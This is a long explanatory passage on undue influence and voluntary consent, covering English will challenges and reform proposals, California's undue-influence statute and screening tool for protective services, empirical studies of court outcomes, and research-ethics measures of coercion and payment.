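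Other evidence suggested that Anna knew her own mind. At the first meeting, she rejected several of Rita's suggestions. When she returned without Rita to sign the will, she changed it so that all four children would share whatever was left after the gift of the house. Her doctor asked whether she was under pressure, and she said no. A friend of Rita's who lived with them said that Anna was "not a push-over".

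Judge Hodge had not found this reassuring, because none of the changes affected the house and he thought the solicitor and the doctor had in effect taken Anna's word that she was acting freely. A woman who was afraid of her daughter might indeed have told her doctor that nobody was pressuring her. But Anna told both professionals, when Rita was not there, that she wanted Rita to have the house, and she gave the doctor clear reasons. It is hard to know what else she could have done to show that the decision was hers.

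If Anna had given Rita the house while she was alive, the outcome might have depended on different evidence. Anna's sons could have pointed to her dependence on Rita and the value of the house. If the judge had thought the gift too large to be explained by gratitude, Rita would have had to show that her mother acted freely. The solicitor's notes might have been enough, but any remaining doubt would have counted against Rita instead of her brothers.

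Challengers do sometimes win with circumstantial evidence. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a case in which a judge rejected a will that Mrs Jones had made under the influence of her daughter, Ceri Jones. No lawyer or doctor was involved when Mrs Jones signed it. Ceri denied helping to prepare the will, despite evidence that she had, and continued to distance her mother from family, friends, social workers and the police. Isolating a mother like this is harder to explain as mere persuasion than booking an appointment with a solicitor.

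In May 2025, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded that undue influence over wills is too hard to prove. Today's Family Lawyer's *Marriage, cohabitation and undue influence amongst key recommendations* quotes the Commission's report as saying that when the evidence is only circumstantial, a court is likely to decide that the testator "was persuaded legitimately, rather than coerced". The pressure often comes from someone close to the testator and happens in private, and the testator has usually died by the time anyone complains.

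The Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* proposes letting judges infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. Today's Wills and Probate's *Coercive control* notes that judges would consider the suspected person's behaviour, among other things. According to Macfarlanes' *modernising wills the law commission publishes its final report*, whoever relies on the will would then have to satisfy the court that there was no undue influence. Nelsons' *The Law Commissioner’s update to the Wills Act 1837* adds that a judge could infer undue influence over a single gift and leave the rest of the will alone.

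In a case like Anna's, the argument would probably move to whether the sons had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Rita's untrue evidence might have been enough to establish those grounds, and she would then have needed evidence from the solicitor and the doctor to win. The law firm Stevens & Bolton expects that the change would significantly lower the threshold and could lead to more litigation. Some of the extra claims would come from merely disappointed relatives, and defending a will is expensive even when the defence succeeds. But under the present rule, someone who coerces a person into changing a will without witnesses will usually keep the money.

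The government has not yet decided. *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee wrote to ministers in October 2026 to complain that nothing was happening. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, replied that work was "actively progressing" and a formal response would come as soon as possible. She was most positive about electronic wills. As of late November 2026, anyone challenging a will still had to meet the standard in *Rea v Rea*.

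### Impaired consent or wrongful conduct

Lawyers disagree about whether "undue" describes the influencer's conduct or its effect on the other person's decision. The legal scholars Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued that the doctrine is about impaired consent, so a judge can set a gift aside even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Craigie reports that critics think it is a fiction to say someone like Margaret gave no effective consent, because she knows what she is signing and intends to sign it. They also find it somewhat insulting to describe her decision-making as impaired, and would look for wrongful conduct by Paul instead.

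Both sides can quote *Etridge*. Lord Nicholls said the doctrine of undue influence exists so that influence "is not abused", which sounds like a rule against misconduct. But he also said influence is undue when it would not be fair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of the person's free will, which is a test about the person who consented.

T's mother's influence is hard to explain if the doctrine requires wrongdoing. She sincerely believed that a transfusion was a sin, and Donaldson assumed that she cared more about her daughter's eternal salvation than about prolonging her life on earth. Craigie finds it hard to see bad conduct in this. One could answer that good intentions do not excuse pressing a sick and sedated woman to refuse treatment that might save her life. But nobody knew whether the mother had nagged her, threatened her or quietly prayed with her, so the judges would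 have had very little evidence if they had needed to find misconduct.

The case does not entirely fit Birks and Chin's account either. Pain and pethidine had also affected T's decision, and if impaired consent were all that mattered, the judges could have treated the case as one about capacity. For undue influence, another person must be the cause. Lindley likewise said in *Allcard v Skinner* that the doctrine does not cover an enthusiast carried away by her own enthusiasm, unless someone else's undue influence produced it.

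Mindy Chen-Wishart, another legal scholar, rejects the choice between the two views. She observes that English judges often use words that suggest bad conduct but do not require it before they infer undue influence. In her view, undue influence depends on whether the outcome is unfair by the standards of the relationship. If an adult son guarantees his father's debts, a judge in a society that expects great deference to parents is less likely to find undue influence. This fits the presumption fairly well, since someone has to decide which gifts need explaining. It also means judges apply social expectations that Margaret may not share.

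It may be reasonable to care more about fault in disputes over money than in medical ones. A judge who sets aside a gift takes it away from the recipient, which is easier to justify if the recipient behaved badly. T's mother lost no property when the doctors gave her daughter blood. The question in the hospital was whether T had made a decision the doctors had to respect, and her mother's sincerity had no bearing on that.

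Suppose Paul expects to gain nothing from Margaret's death but honestly thinks that dialysis is cruel, and tells her so every night. Her doctor can see her alone on a day when she is rested and ask whether she would still want to stop if Paul wanted her to carry on. The doctor does not need to decide whether Paul is behaving badly.

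## Using a checklist to detect undue influence

California's statutory definition of undue influence, in force since January 2014, lists the kinds of evidence judges must consider. Researchers have turned the list into a form, which a social worker could fill in about Margaret and Paul while the money is still in her account.

### How California arrived at four factors

California's older definition of undue influence dates from 1872 and still applies to contracts. It covers misusing someone's trust, taking "an unfair advantage of another's weakness of mind", and exploiting someone's distress in a "grossly oppressive" way. It does not specify when an advantage becomes unfair.

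*Undue Influence Updated* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019) describes how that vagueness helped a man named Brock. Brock befriended an older man with an anxiety disorder and became his driver and travelling companion. When the man would not write him a cheque, Brock filled one in and hounded him until he signed it. The man lost about $600,000. Brock was convicted of financial elder abuse and grand theft. In 2006, however, an appeal court held that the 1872 definition was too vague to support a criminal prosecution, and prosecutors did not try him again.

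Judges had already listed more specific signs in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*. Police arrested a schoolteacher on a Saturday on charges of homosexual activity. The next day his superiors came to his home and pressed him to resign, and he did. He was not elderly and had mental capacity. *Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010) lists the appeal court's signs of excessive pressure, which include an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, several persuaders and no outside adviser.

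Quinn and her colleagues did their study for the San Francisco probate court. The court increasingly had to decide whether a living person was under undue influence and needed a conservator, someone the court appoints to manage that person's affairs. They read 25 of the court's files and compared the law with research on cults, prisoners of war, domestic violence and confidence tricks. The same four features kept appearing: a vulnerable victim, a powerful influencer, improper tactics and an unfair result. They had hoped to produce a checklist of six to ten criteria with a threshold, perhaps four to six, for finding undue influence. The legislature adopted the four features without a threshold.

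FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* gives the current text. Undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that makes a person act, or refrain from acting, by overcoming her free will, and that "results in inequity". A judge must consider:

- the victim's vulnerability, for example because of illness, isolation, emotional distress or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known about it;
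- the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer, lawyer, doctor or spiritual adviser;
- the influencer's actions or tactics;
- the equity of the result, including what it cost the victim, whether it departed from her earlier intentions, and whether it was in proportion to the services she received and the length of the relationship.

The statute lists examples of tactics an influencer may use. He may control the victim's medication, sleep, basic necessities, access to information or contact with other people. He may use affection, intimidation or coercion. He may also initiate changes to her property or personal rights, make them hastily, secretly or at inappropriate times and places, or claim to be an expert.

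These examples cover cases that a capacity assessment could easily miss. In *Screening for Undue Influence*, Quinn (2016) describes Mrs D, a 93-year-old millionaire whose younger business associates moved into one of her homes and confined her to a room behind the garage. They told callers she was asleep and convinced her that drug dealers were outside. When her niece went to court, the men coached Mrs D for her mental tests, and one of them took her to Reno and married her. The justice of the peace testified that she understood what she was doing. Perhaps she did, but the men controlled what she knew and whom she could talk to.

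Affection is the strangest tactic on the list, because it is also the most common reason for a gift. Paul may show Margaret exactly the same kindness whether he is fond of her or wants her savings.

### Why judges must look at all four

Jurors get the same list and are told they "must consider all of the following", according to Forms Workflow's *Financial Abuse--"Undue Influence" Explained*. But the statute does not require any particular factor to be present, as *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016) notes, and Quinn and Heisler add that none counts for more than another.

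It makes sense to consider all four together because each can also be present in an innocent relationship. Most people with a carer are ill or dependent, every doctor has authority over patients, and haste may only mean that somebody is dying. A judge who considered only vulnerability would suspect almost every gift from a frail person and could miss a case like the schoolteacher's.

The statute also provides that an unfair result, "without more", does not prove undue influence. If it did, a relative could win by pointing to the size of a gift, and people would lose the freedom to be generous in ways their families dislike. But an unfair result can still be useful evidence when it is out of character for the giver. Quinn and Heisler describe Mrs C, aged 75, who gave her neighbours $14,000 to buy a boat shortly after her husband died. Her friends and relatives said she had never been generous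 and had never liked boats.

Fairness is also hard to judge separately from the other questions. According to *Assessing Undue Influence*, a will counts as equitable if it matches what the person wanted, however badly it treats her family. This protects Margaret's freedom, but a judge might have to know whether she really wanted Paul to have the money before deciding if the result was fair.

The statute also does not define how much persuasion counts as "excessive persuasion". In *Lintz v. Lintz* (2014), an appeal court remarked that the phrase "may not be entirely clear" and noted that the legislature had not meant to replace the existing case law. Judges now know what evidence to look at, but they still have to decide when persuasion becomes excessive.

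### The screening tool

The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016) is a form for Adult Protective Services, the agencies that investigate abuse of older and disabled adults. For each of the four factors, the worker ticks any items that apply and writes down the evidence. The worker then ticks up to four summary boxes, such as "Victim appears to be vulnerable", but does not calculate a score. Suggested next steps include a capacity assessment, interviews with neighbours and a call to the bank.

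Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed the tool using four focus groups with 33 protective-service staff, a pilot with 15 staff, and interviews with two administrators and four experts on elder abuse. Quinn's slides describe the pilot slightly differently, with 11 of the 19 focus group members who had caseloads trying the draft and reporting on 15 cases.

Nobody appears to have tested the tool's accuracy against established cases of undue influence. The 2017 paper left testing of the tool's reliability and validity to future work. Heisler (2023), in *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual*, still describes it as unvalidated and suitable for screening but not for assessment. Heisler also describes it as probably inadmissible in court, although one reviewer of the draft had said they would "absolutely use the tool as evidence in criminal cases".

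The pilot could show whether staff were able to complete the form, but not whether the people they flagged were really under undue influence. To test that, researchers would need to give workers a mix of cases where undue influence was known to have occurred and cases where it was known not to have, without telling them which were which. Two workers could also assess each case separately, since some experts worried that different workers would form different impressions of the same situation.

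Other checklists have the same weakness. In 2016, *Assessing Undue Influence* reported that nobody had validated any instrument for measuring undue influence or vulnerability to it. Blum and Gómez-Durán (2018), in *The Encyclopedia of Elder Care*, describe five models and recommend using several of them to improve accuracy. But the models share many criteria, especially dependency and isolation, so they could easily give the same wrong result. One of them, IDEAL, stands for isolation, dependency, emotional manipulation, acquiescence and loss. Acquiescence means the victim's apparent consent, which is also present when somebody agrees freely.

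### Filling in the form for Margaret

Suppose a worker fills in the form about Margaret's proposed gift using only the facts of the opening case. The worker then learns that Paul has asked Margaret for the money every evening, hidden letters from her daughter and told her that her family has forgotten her.

| Part of the form | Items ticked on the opening facts | Items added by the new facts |
|---|---|---|
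| Vulnerability | Poor health; depends on others for care; Paul knows this | Isolated from others |
| Authority | Caregiver; access to her home | None |
| Tactics | Moved into her home | Repeated requests that benefit him; isolates her from mail; "poisons relationships" |
| Outcome | Excessive gift for the length and nature of the relationship; possible loss of will to live | Change in earlier plans, if she had meant the money for her daughter |

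The worker can tick something in every category without any evidence that Paul has done anything wrong. Many honest carers live with the people they look after. Margaret may want to stop dialysis because she has lost the will to live, or because she has thought it over and finds the treatment unbearable.

Most of the new ticks concern tactics, so further investigation would be most useful there. Heisler suggests asking whose idea the transaction was, whether the client sees fewer people than before, and how she used to make important decisions. If a lawyer was involved, the worker should find out who chose the lawyer, who drove the client to the appointment, and whether she had time alone there. It would also be useful to ask whether she can make decisions that the suspected influencer does not like.

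Heisler also advises putting the events on a timeline. If Margaret's daughter stopped visiting a month after Paul moved in, and Margaret changed her plans for the money a month after that, the worker should find out why. The order of events could not prove that Paul caused either change, but the worker would know which conversations to ask about. Margaret may not be a reliable witness, because people under undue influence can be attached to the influencer and want to protect him.

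*Assessing Undue Influence* argues that mental health experts can say most about the victim's vulnerability, less about the influencer's authority, even less about the influencer's tactics, and nothing about whether the result is fair. Blum and Gómez-Durán disagree. They criticise experts who concentrate on the victim's mental abilities, and want them to analyse the influencer's behaviour as well.

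The narrower role seems safer for Margaret. A psychiatrist can test her memory and explore whether she feels able to say no to Paul, but has no special skill at finding out whether he hid the letters. Judges may give an expert's opinion a lot of weight anyway. In a survey that *Assessing Undue Influence* cites, 84% of 119 probate judges said expert testimony on undue influence was somewhat or extremely influential.

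Ticked boxes lead only to further enquiries, so a mistaken suspicion need not take away Margaret's right to make the gift. But an agency that acted on the checklist alone could interfere with many free choices, especially if undue influence were rare among the people it screened.

### What happens when these cases reach court

California also gives challengers a legal advantage when a carer inherits. Horton (2008) described an earlier version, which presumed that a bequest to a dependent adult's carer was invalid. It applied to any non-relative who provided health or social services to someone over 64 whose abilities had declined with age. No other state had such a rule at the time.

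According to the *50 State Undue Influence Project*, the current presumption requires the recipient to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that fraud or undue influence did not produce the gift. If he fails, he pays the costs of the case, including reasonable lawyers' fees. If he drafted the document, he cannot rebut the presumption. A carer in Paul's position who inherited under a will could therefore be much worse off in California than in England, where judges do not presume undue influence over wills.

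The law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord call this presumption part of the "new undue influence". The term also covers civil claims for elder abuse by undue influence, and requests for double damages and lawyers' fees when someone has acted in bad faith. For ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence*, they collected 6,817 California probate and trust matters by hand to study the effects of these laws. They found 175 cases of alleged undue influence, and in 100 of them the challenger used at least one of the new laws.

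Only nine of the 175 cases reached a verdict, and 121 settled. California courts must approve most settlements of this kind, so Horton and Weisbord could find the terms of 57 of them in the court records. They calculated a success rate for each by dividing what the challenger received by what she would have received by winning at trial. A challenger who settled for $40,000 in a case worth $100,000 would have a success rate of 40%.

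Challengers who relied only on the traditional law succeeded 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 51.9% for those who used the new laws, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The difference was statistically significant. At trial, however, challengers won only one of the nine verdicts, and none recovered double damages or the other new remedies.

The new laws probably give challengers more bargaining power, because a carer who might have to pay double damages and the other side's legal fees has a good reason to settle. But challengers may also have used the new laws in cases that were already stronger. The comparison groups the presumption with the other new laws, so it does not show how much the presumption contributed.

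A higher success rate also doesn't show that the results were more accurate. If Paul returned half of Margaret's money, he might be guilty, or he might be honest but unable to risk losing the case. With so few verdicts, researchers would also struggle to find enough established cases to test the screening tool.

### Do courts punish unusual bequests?

Some scholars argue that judges and juries use undue influence doctrine to enforce their own ideas about who deserves an inheritance. Melanie Leslie argued in *Myth of Testamentary Freedom* that courts use "the covert manipulation of doctrine" to impose a moral duty to provide for family. On this view, a will that favours a friend, a carer or an unmarried partner is more likely to fail than one that favours a relative.

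Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, agrees and would abolish the doctrine for wills. She defends her view with a case that seems to count against it. Rose Lakatosh was elderly, lived alone and saw almost nobody from her family. Roger Jacobs began visiting her every day and helping with errands. Within months, she had given him power of attorney and made a will leaving him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. Jacobs's second cousin drafted the will. Jacobs then used the power of attorney to transfer more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend, while Lakatosh ended up living in "squalor and filth". After her death, a court rejected the will.

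Spivack replies that the doctrine did not protect Lakatosh while Jacobs was taking her money. It then benefited relatives who had abandoned her instead of Jacobs, whom she had called an "angel of mercy". Spivack also thinks the court could have rejected the will on other grounds. Even if it could not, she would rather let Jacobs inherit than put other people's unusual wills at risk.

Her point about timing is good, and California's screening tool partly addresses it because a social worker can use it while the victim is alive. Her defence of letting the will stand is less persuasive. Lakatosh may have loved Jacobs, but a court could reasonably doubt a will that favoured him when his cousin drafted it and he was the only person she saw regularly.

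Horton and Weisbord found that challengers who were related to the person who had made the will or trust did no better than unrelated challengers, which does not support the claim that courts favour families. Being legally family did not prevent suspicion either. In four cases, challengers accused a spouse of undue influence and said the marriage was a sham. One of those weddings took place less than a week before the death.

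This study is better evidence about ordinary disputes than a collection of appeal judgments, since few disputes reach appeal. But the cases came from two counties, Alameda and San Francisco, and judges and juries elsewhere may treat an unmarried partner less favorably. A study of 175 disputes could also miss a small bias.

Older evidence suggests bias against women. Veena Murthy reviewed 266 appeal cases from 1986 to 1995 and found that judges upheld claims of undue influence against 61.8% of women's wills but only 30.3% of men's. The women's cases may have differed in other ways, so later researchers sent two written cases to 827 probate judges in nine states, changing only the sexes of the testator and the beneficiary between versions.

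| Share of judges who found undue influence | Woman's will | Man's will |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| Second case | 61.5% | 65.6% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 117 judges replied, so the survey could have missed a modest bias, and those who did reply may be unusually careful about bias. Judges may also have reasoned differently about men and women. In the first case, those who found undue influence tended to stress frailty when the testator was a woman and suspicious circumstances when the testator was a man. California's list would not prevent this, because the statute does not set the weight of each factor.

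The researchers adapted both cases from real ones. In the first, the original court found undue influence, but only 17.8% of the surveyed judges did. In the second, the original court did not find it, but 64.2% of the judges did. The surveyed judges read only short summaries, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a screening tool that matched the original verdicts would have disagreed with most of the surveyed judges in both cases.

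## Testing whether consent to treatment or research is voluntary

Doctors and researchers need a person's voluntary consent before they operate on her or give her an experimental drug. The best-known statement of this requirement comes from Nuremberg, where an American military tribunal tried Nazi doctors for their experiments on prisoners. The tribunal called voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and required that the person have "free power of choice", without force, fraud, deceit, duress or any other form of constraint (Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman, 2009, *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*).

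That covers the obvious abuses, but it helps little with a patient whose own doctor invites her to join a trial, or an unemployed man who joins one for the money. The American regulations on research mention coercion and undue influence but define neither. In 2009 they listed groups likely to be vulnerable to both, including children, prisoners, pregnant women and poor people, and required additional safeguards for them. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research, added their own rules, such as limits on payment. The boards had little evidence that these rules were necessary or effective.

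### Four conditions for involuntary consent

Paul Appelbaum helped devise the four-ability test that American doctors use to assess capacity. He and his co-authors later based a similar test for voluntariness on how the law treats consent, contracts, wills and confessions. They presume that a choice is voluntary, and count it as involuntary only if an external, intentional and illegitimate influence caused it.

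If Paul tells Margaret that he will leave her without food over the weekend unless she signs a form, his threat meets the first three conditions. It meets the fourth if she would not have signed otherwise.

Appelbaum and colleagues treat a decision as involuntary only if the influence on it comes from outside the person. In *Colorado v. Connelly*, for example, a man confessed to a murder and later argued that hallucinated voices had coerced him. The US Supreme Court upheld the confession because he had no evidence that the police had coerced him. Appelbaum and colleagues conclude that confusion, fear or unreasonable hope may make a decision incompetent or unwise, but not involuntary.

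The case supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because the court was deciding whether the Constitution prevented the state from using the confession, and police conduct was central to that question. A doctor needs to know whether a patient has really agreed to an operation, so it would be strange to ignore any voices the patient hears. The doctor could consider them when assessing capacity. That works well for hallucinations, but not for a patient whose illness drives her choice and who still passes the capacity assessment, as some women with anorexia do.

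An influence is illegitimate if, by generally accepted moral norms, the person exerting it has no right to act that way. A wife may tell her husband that she will leave unless he joins a study to get treatment for his drinking, because spouses are generally free to end a marriage. But his doctor may not threaten to stop treating him unless he joins, because the doctor has taken on a duty to look after him.

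The husband may find his wife's ultimatum much harder to resist than pressure from his doctor, since he could perhaps find another doctor. Legitimacy depends on what the other person has a right to do, so it can be a poor guide to how free the husband is. But if his wife's ultimatum invalidated his consent, researchers would have to turn him away, and he could lose both the treatment and the marriage. It seems better to let him decide which he would rather give up.

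Other family ultimatums are harder to judge. A researcher told Appelbaum and colleagues about a man whose family said he could not live at home unless he joined a study that provided free addiction treatment. He was allowed to enrol, but Appelbaum and colleagues think it clearly unacceptable to withhold a patient's disability cheque until she agrees to take part. In cases between these two, an assessor can rely only on "generally accepted moral norms". The test would also be hard to apply to *Re T*, because nobody knew what T's mother had said to her.

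The last condition is that the influence must cause the choice. If a researcher threatens someone who was going to agree anyway, the threat is wrong but the consent is still voluntary. People often have several reasons for agreeing, though. A 36-year-old man joined a treatment study for substance abuse after his boss suggested it. He rated the pressure five out of ten for both importance and unfairness, and said half his motivation was to please his boss. He also said he needed the help and was extremely pleased to be in the study. Even he may not know whether he would have joined without the pressure.

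Pressure on someone who has already decided can also be a problem because he may change his mind. A volunteer can normally leave a study at any time, but if his boss is still pressing him, he may be unable to leave freely even though he joined by choice. The four conditions can cover this case only if somebody treats staying in the study as a new decision and asks him about it.

### Choices made in desperate circumstances

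An intentional influence is a deliberate attempt by another person to affect the choice. Poverty, a lack of other treatments or the culture of a workplace may affect a choice profoundly, but Appelbaum and colleagues think these do not make it involuntary, except perhaps in extraordinary cases. Otherwise, they argue, society would have to exclude all poor people, and everyone who works at an academic medical centre, from deciding whether to take part in research.

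The strength of their argument depends on how desperate the circumstances are. A woman with cancer and no health insurance might join a trial because she has no other way to get treatment. Another woman might join because her doctor has threatened to stop treating her. Both believe they must take part or go without care, and they may be equally afraid, but only the second woman's consent is involuntary under the test.

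The two cases differ in the effect of intervening. If the hospital stops the doctor from making the threat, his patient keeps her treatment and can decide about the trial on its merits, but if it declares the uninsured woman's consent invalid, she loses the only treatment she has been offered. That is a good reason to accept her consent, though it does not show that she had much freedom. Calling her choice "voluntary" may also make it too easy to forget that somebody could have offered her better options.

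Researchers can also benefit from desperation that they did not cause. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, which concerns research in Kenya, describes "ethics dumping", in which researchers keep payments and other benefits low by working in places where people have few other sources of cash. Nobody threatens the volunteers, and each gains an option, so their consent would ordinarily pass the four conditions. A review board that relied on those conditions alone would miss the possibility of exploitation, in which researchers take unfair advantage of people who have little choice.

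The test does apply when somebody deliberately uses a person's circumstances to control her. Margaret depends on Paul for her meals and may agree to whatever he suggests because she dreads finding another carer. If he has done nothing to encourage that dread, her dependence is a background circumstance. But if he has sent away the neighbour who used to bring her lunch so that she will be afraid to refuse him, he has intentionally created some of that dependence. Appelbaum and colleagues warn that such manipulation is easier to carry out and harder to detect in prisons and other institutions that control every part of a person's life, and the same may be true in a home with one carer and no visitors.

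### Should the choice also have to be authentic?

The psychiatrist Laura Weiss Roberts defines voluntarism as more than freedom from other people's interference. In *Informed Consent and the Capacity for Voluntarism* (2002), she describes it as the ability to act on one's authentic sense of "what is good, right, and best", given one's situation, values and history, and to choose freely and without coercion.

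Roberts groups the influences on this ability into four areas:

- development, such as a teenager's growing ability to form values of her own;
- illness, including the indecision of depression and the effects of severe pain;
- psychological issues and cultural and religious values;
- external features, such as a rushed decision, a large payment or a domineering relative.

On this account, desperation matters even when nobody caused it. Roberts notes that suffering can push people towards decisions that conflict with their values or earlier choices, and that good pain control can radically change what patients consent to, including at the end of life. She also wants greater clarity and commitment when the stakes are high. If Margaret were in pain, her doctor would treat the pain and give her time to talk about what matters to her before acting on her wish to stop dialysis.

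Appelbaum and colleagues reply that Roberts assumes an "authentic" choice that exists independently of everything influencing the person at the time. They argue that the law of consent does not work this way and that nobody could apply this idea in a research setting.

This is a persuasive objection to a pass-or-fail test. Roberts says that religious and cultural values can strengthen voluntarism, weaken it or make it less relevant. An assessor evaluating a Jehovah's Witness would have to decide whether her faith limited her choice or was the source of it, and two assessors could easily disagree. But the four conditions are also hard to apply. The researchers who proposed them admit that legitimacy and causation can be difficult to establish, and in 2009 they knew of no validated tool for assessing them.

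Roberts's list helps a doctor improve a patient's decision more than it helps the doctor judge whether that decision is voluntary. A doctor can treat the patient's pain, postpone a form until tomorrow or ask a domineering son to wait outside without a theory of the authentic self. If the patient gives the same answer afterwards, the doctor has better grounds for accepting it.

### From persuasion to coercion

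In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp placed influences on a scale according to how far they control a person, with persuasion at one end, coercion at the other, and manipulation covering a wide range in between. *Questioning the Voluntary Nature of Informed Consent* (Lim, 2002) summarises a 2002 review in which Robert Nelson and Jon Merz used the same three categories. The table shows what each category could look like when a doctor recruits patients for a trial.

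| Influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives reasons that the patient can accept or reject | The doctor explains why the new drug may help |
| Manipulation of options | Changes the choices available | The doctor offers free scans to patients who join |
| Manipulation of information | Changes how the choices appear | The doctor does not mention the other treatments |
| Psychological manipulation | Works on the patient's feelings | The doctor keeps urging a patient who plainly does not want to join |
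| Coercion | Makes a credible threat of harm | The doctor says that patients who refuse will lose their care |

Appelbaum and colleagues write that the four-condition model mostly agrees with Faden and Beauchamp's. The main difference is that Faden and Beauchamp give more weight to whether the person can resist. In their model, a wife's ultimatum may control her husband's decision even though she has every right to issue it, and a doctor's threat may not control a patient who dismisses it and finds another doctor.

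The assessor needs to know about the patient as well as the influence. Nelson and Merz think that old, poor or seriously ill people may give in to a threat that others could resist. They also describe a patient's trust as a form of power, which a doctor can use without realising it. This is a problem for the requirement that an influence be intentional. A doctor who sighs when a trusting patient hesitates may change the patient's mind without meaning to.

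Lim reports that Nelson and Merz wanted researchers to have to prove that they had not coerced or unduly influenced anybody. Appelbaum and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever doubts the consent. The disagreement resembles the one over gifts and wills, where the outcome may depend on who has that burden. Researchers would struggle to prove that nobody applied any pressure, but they could at least have someone other than the patient's own doctor ask for her consent.

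### Measuring pressure and the feeling of pressure

To apply the four conditions, an assessor could first ask what led the person to the decision. The assessor would then identify anything another person did deliberately, find out whether the other person had a right to do it, and examine how much it affected the decision.

The same three researchers turned this approach into a questionnaire for *Voluntariness of Consent to Research: A Preliminary Empirical Investigation*. They interviewed 88 people who had recently joined clinical trials on addiction, cancer, HIV, heart disease or depression at one university medical centre. Each person rated 14 possible motives for joining, then described any offers, pressures or threats and rated how influential and how unfair each had been.

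Thirty-one people (35%) reported an offer, three (3%) reported pressure, and nobody reported a threat. Twenty-six of the 31 rated the offer's importance in the lower half of a ten-point scale. The low rate of pressure was surprising because the researchers had elsewhere described pressure as probably the most common constraint on voluntary decisions about research.

The participants also completed a modified MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale, which has five true-or-false statements. Higher scores mean the person felt more coerced. Of the 86 people with scores, 65 scored zero and nobody scored above two. Most of the answers that counted towards coercion were to one statement, "It was my idea to sign up for the research project". People may have marked it false just because a doctor had mentioned the trial first. On a ten-step ladder, 73 of 85 people placed their decision on the top step,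 "completely voluntary".

These results are reassuring about the people interviewed, but all of them had agreed to join a trial and to be interviewed about it. The study therefore missed anyone whom a relative had pressured into refusing, and people who resented the research staff may have declined the interview. Oddly, people who placed more importance on helping others tended to score higher for coercion. Appelbaum and his co-authors suggest that those who feel morally compelled to help may feel less free to say no. If so, a high score can reflect a strong conscience rather than pressure from somebody else.

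Researchers originally developed the scale for psychiatric admissions, as part of the MacArthur Admission Experience Survey. *Satisfaction and Perceived Coercion in Voluntary Hospitalisations* describes the short version, whose 16 items cover the patient's freedom, choice and control over coming into hospital, whether anyone threatened or forced her, and whether she had a chance to give her opinion. Păun, Pavel and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived coercion in psychiatric inpatients*, tested a Romanian translation on 137 patients in Bucharest and reported an internal consistency of 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. Patients who gave an answer indicating coercion on one item therefore tended to do so on the others. This is evidence that the items measure something in common, but it does not establish that anyone had coerced the patients who scored highly.

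The Decision Making Control Instrument, by Victoria Miller, Nelson and others, also relies on people's own impressions. Parents deciding about treatment or research for a sick child use it to report how much they felt in control of the decision and how much other people controlled it.

A patient may feel pressured to join a trial because she wrongly believes that her doctor will be angry if she refuses. Under the four conditions, her consent is still legally voluntary because her fear comes from her own mistake. But Appelbaum and colleagues regard it as ethically troubling, since she is not making an informed choice. The doctor can correct the mistake by telling her, before she signs, that her care will be the same whatever she decides.

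A patient can also be threatened or deceived without feeling coerced. She may not believe that anyone will carry out the threat or, more worryingly, she may not know that somebody has influenced her. If Paul has hidden her daughter's letters and Margaret now wants to leave him everything, she could truthfully answer that the idea was hers and that nobody had threatened her, and she would score zero on a scale of perceived coercion. Such scales can detect open pressure but are likely to miss successful deception.

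Research in poorer countries shows that findings about voluntariness depend heavily on the question asked. In several studies from Africa and Asia, many participants believed that they were not free to refuse or to withdraw, but it was unclear whether researchers had pressed them or they had misunderstood. When participants in another African study were asked directly about the source of any pressure, 6% named the research team and 5% named other doctors or nurses, but nobody said that the pressure had made them unable to refuse. An assessor who asks only one of these questions could be far too worried about whether consent was voluntary, or not worried enough.

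### Does payment make people overlook the risks?

Review boards have long worried about payment. An offer of money adds an option that a person can turn down, so it is usually legitimate under the four conditions. Appelbaum and colleagues make an exception for an offer so large that it leads someone to ignore or undervalue the risks.

They acknowledge that there is no agreement about when an offer becomes that large. In one of their examples, an unemployed 42-year-old man had joined a study of treatment for opiate abuse. He said the $500 he would receive over a year was his most important reason for taking part, and that it helped make the side effects, including rashes, worth accepting. But he also badly needed help with his addiction, and the treatment was free. He had evidently noticed the risks, and it is hard to say he was wrong to accept them.

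In *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of payment in two real trials, one comparing ways to help people stop smoking and the other testing a programme to get hospital patients walking. They randomly assigned 654 people in the first trial and 642 in the second to different payments for joining.

| Trial | Share who joined for no payment | For the middle payment | For the highest payment |
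|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking ($0, $200 or $500) | 21.8% | 35.9% | 47.1% |
| Walking in hospital ($0, $100 or $300) | 45.4% | 48.1% | 43.0% |

The money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial and made no significant difference in the walking trial. To find out whether it also made people less attentive to risk, the researchers asked them how risky they thought the trial was. People who see more risk should be less willing to join than people who see less. If money makes people overlook risk, the gap between the two groups should shrink as the payment grows. It did not shrink in either trial, and the results were precise enough to rule out an effect of the size the researchers had set out to detect. Larger payments also had no significant effect on how long people spent reading about the risks, how well they understood the trial or how coerced they felt.

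This is much better evidence than asking people what they would do in an imaginary trial, but it covers only payments of up to $500 for studies that were probably not very dangerous. The medical news site MDedge also reports that the researchers could not measure how coerced people felt if they declined to take part.

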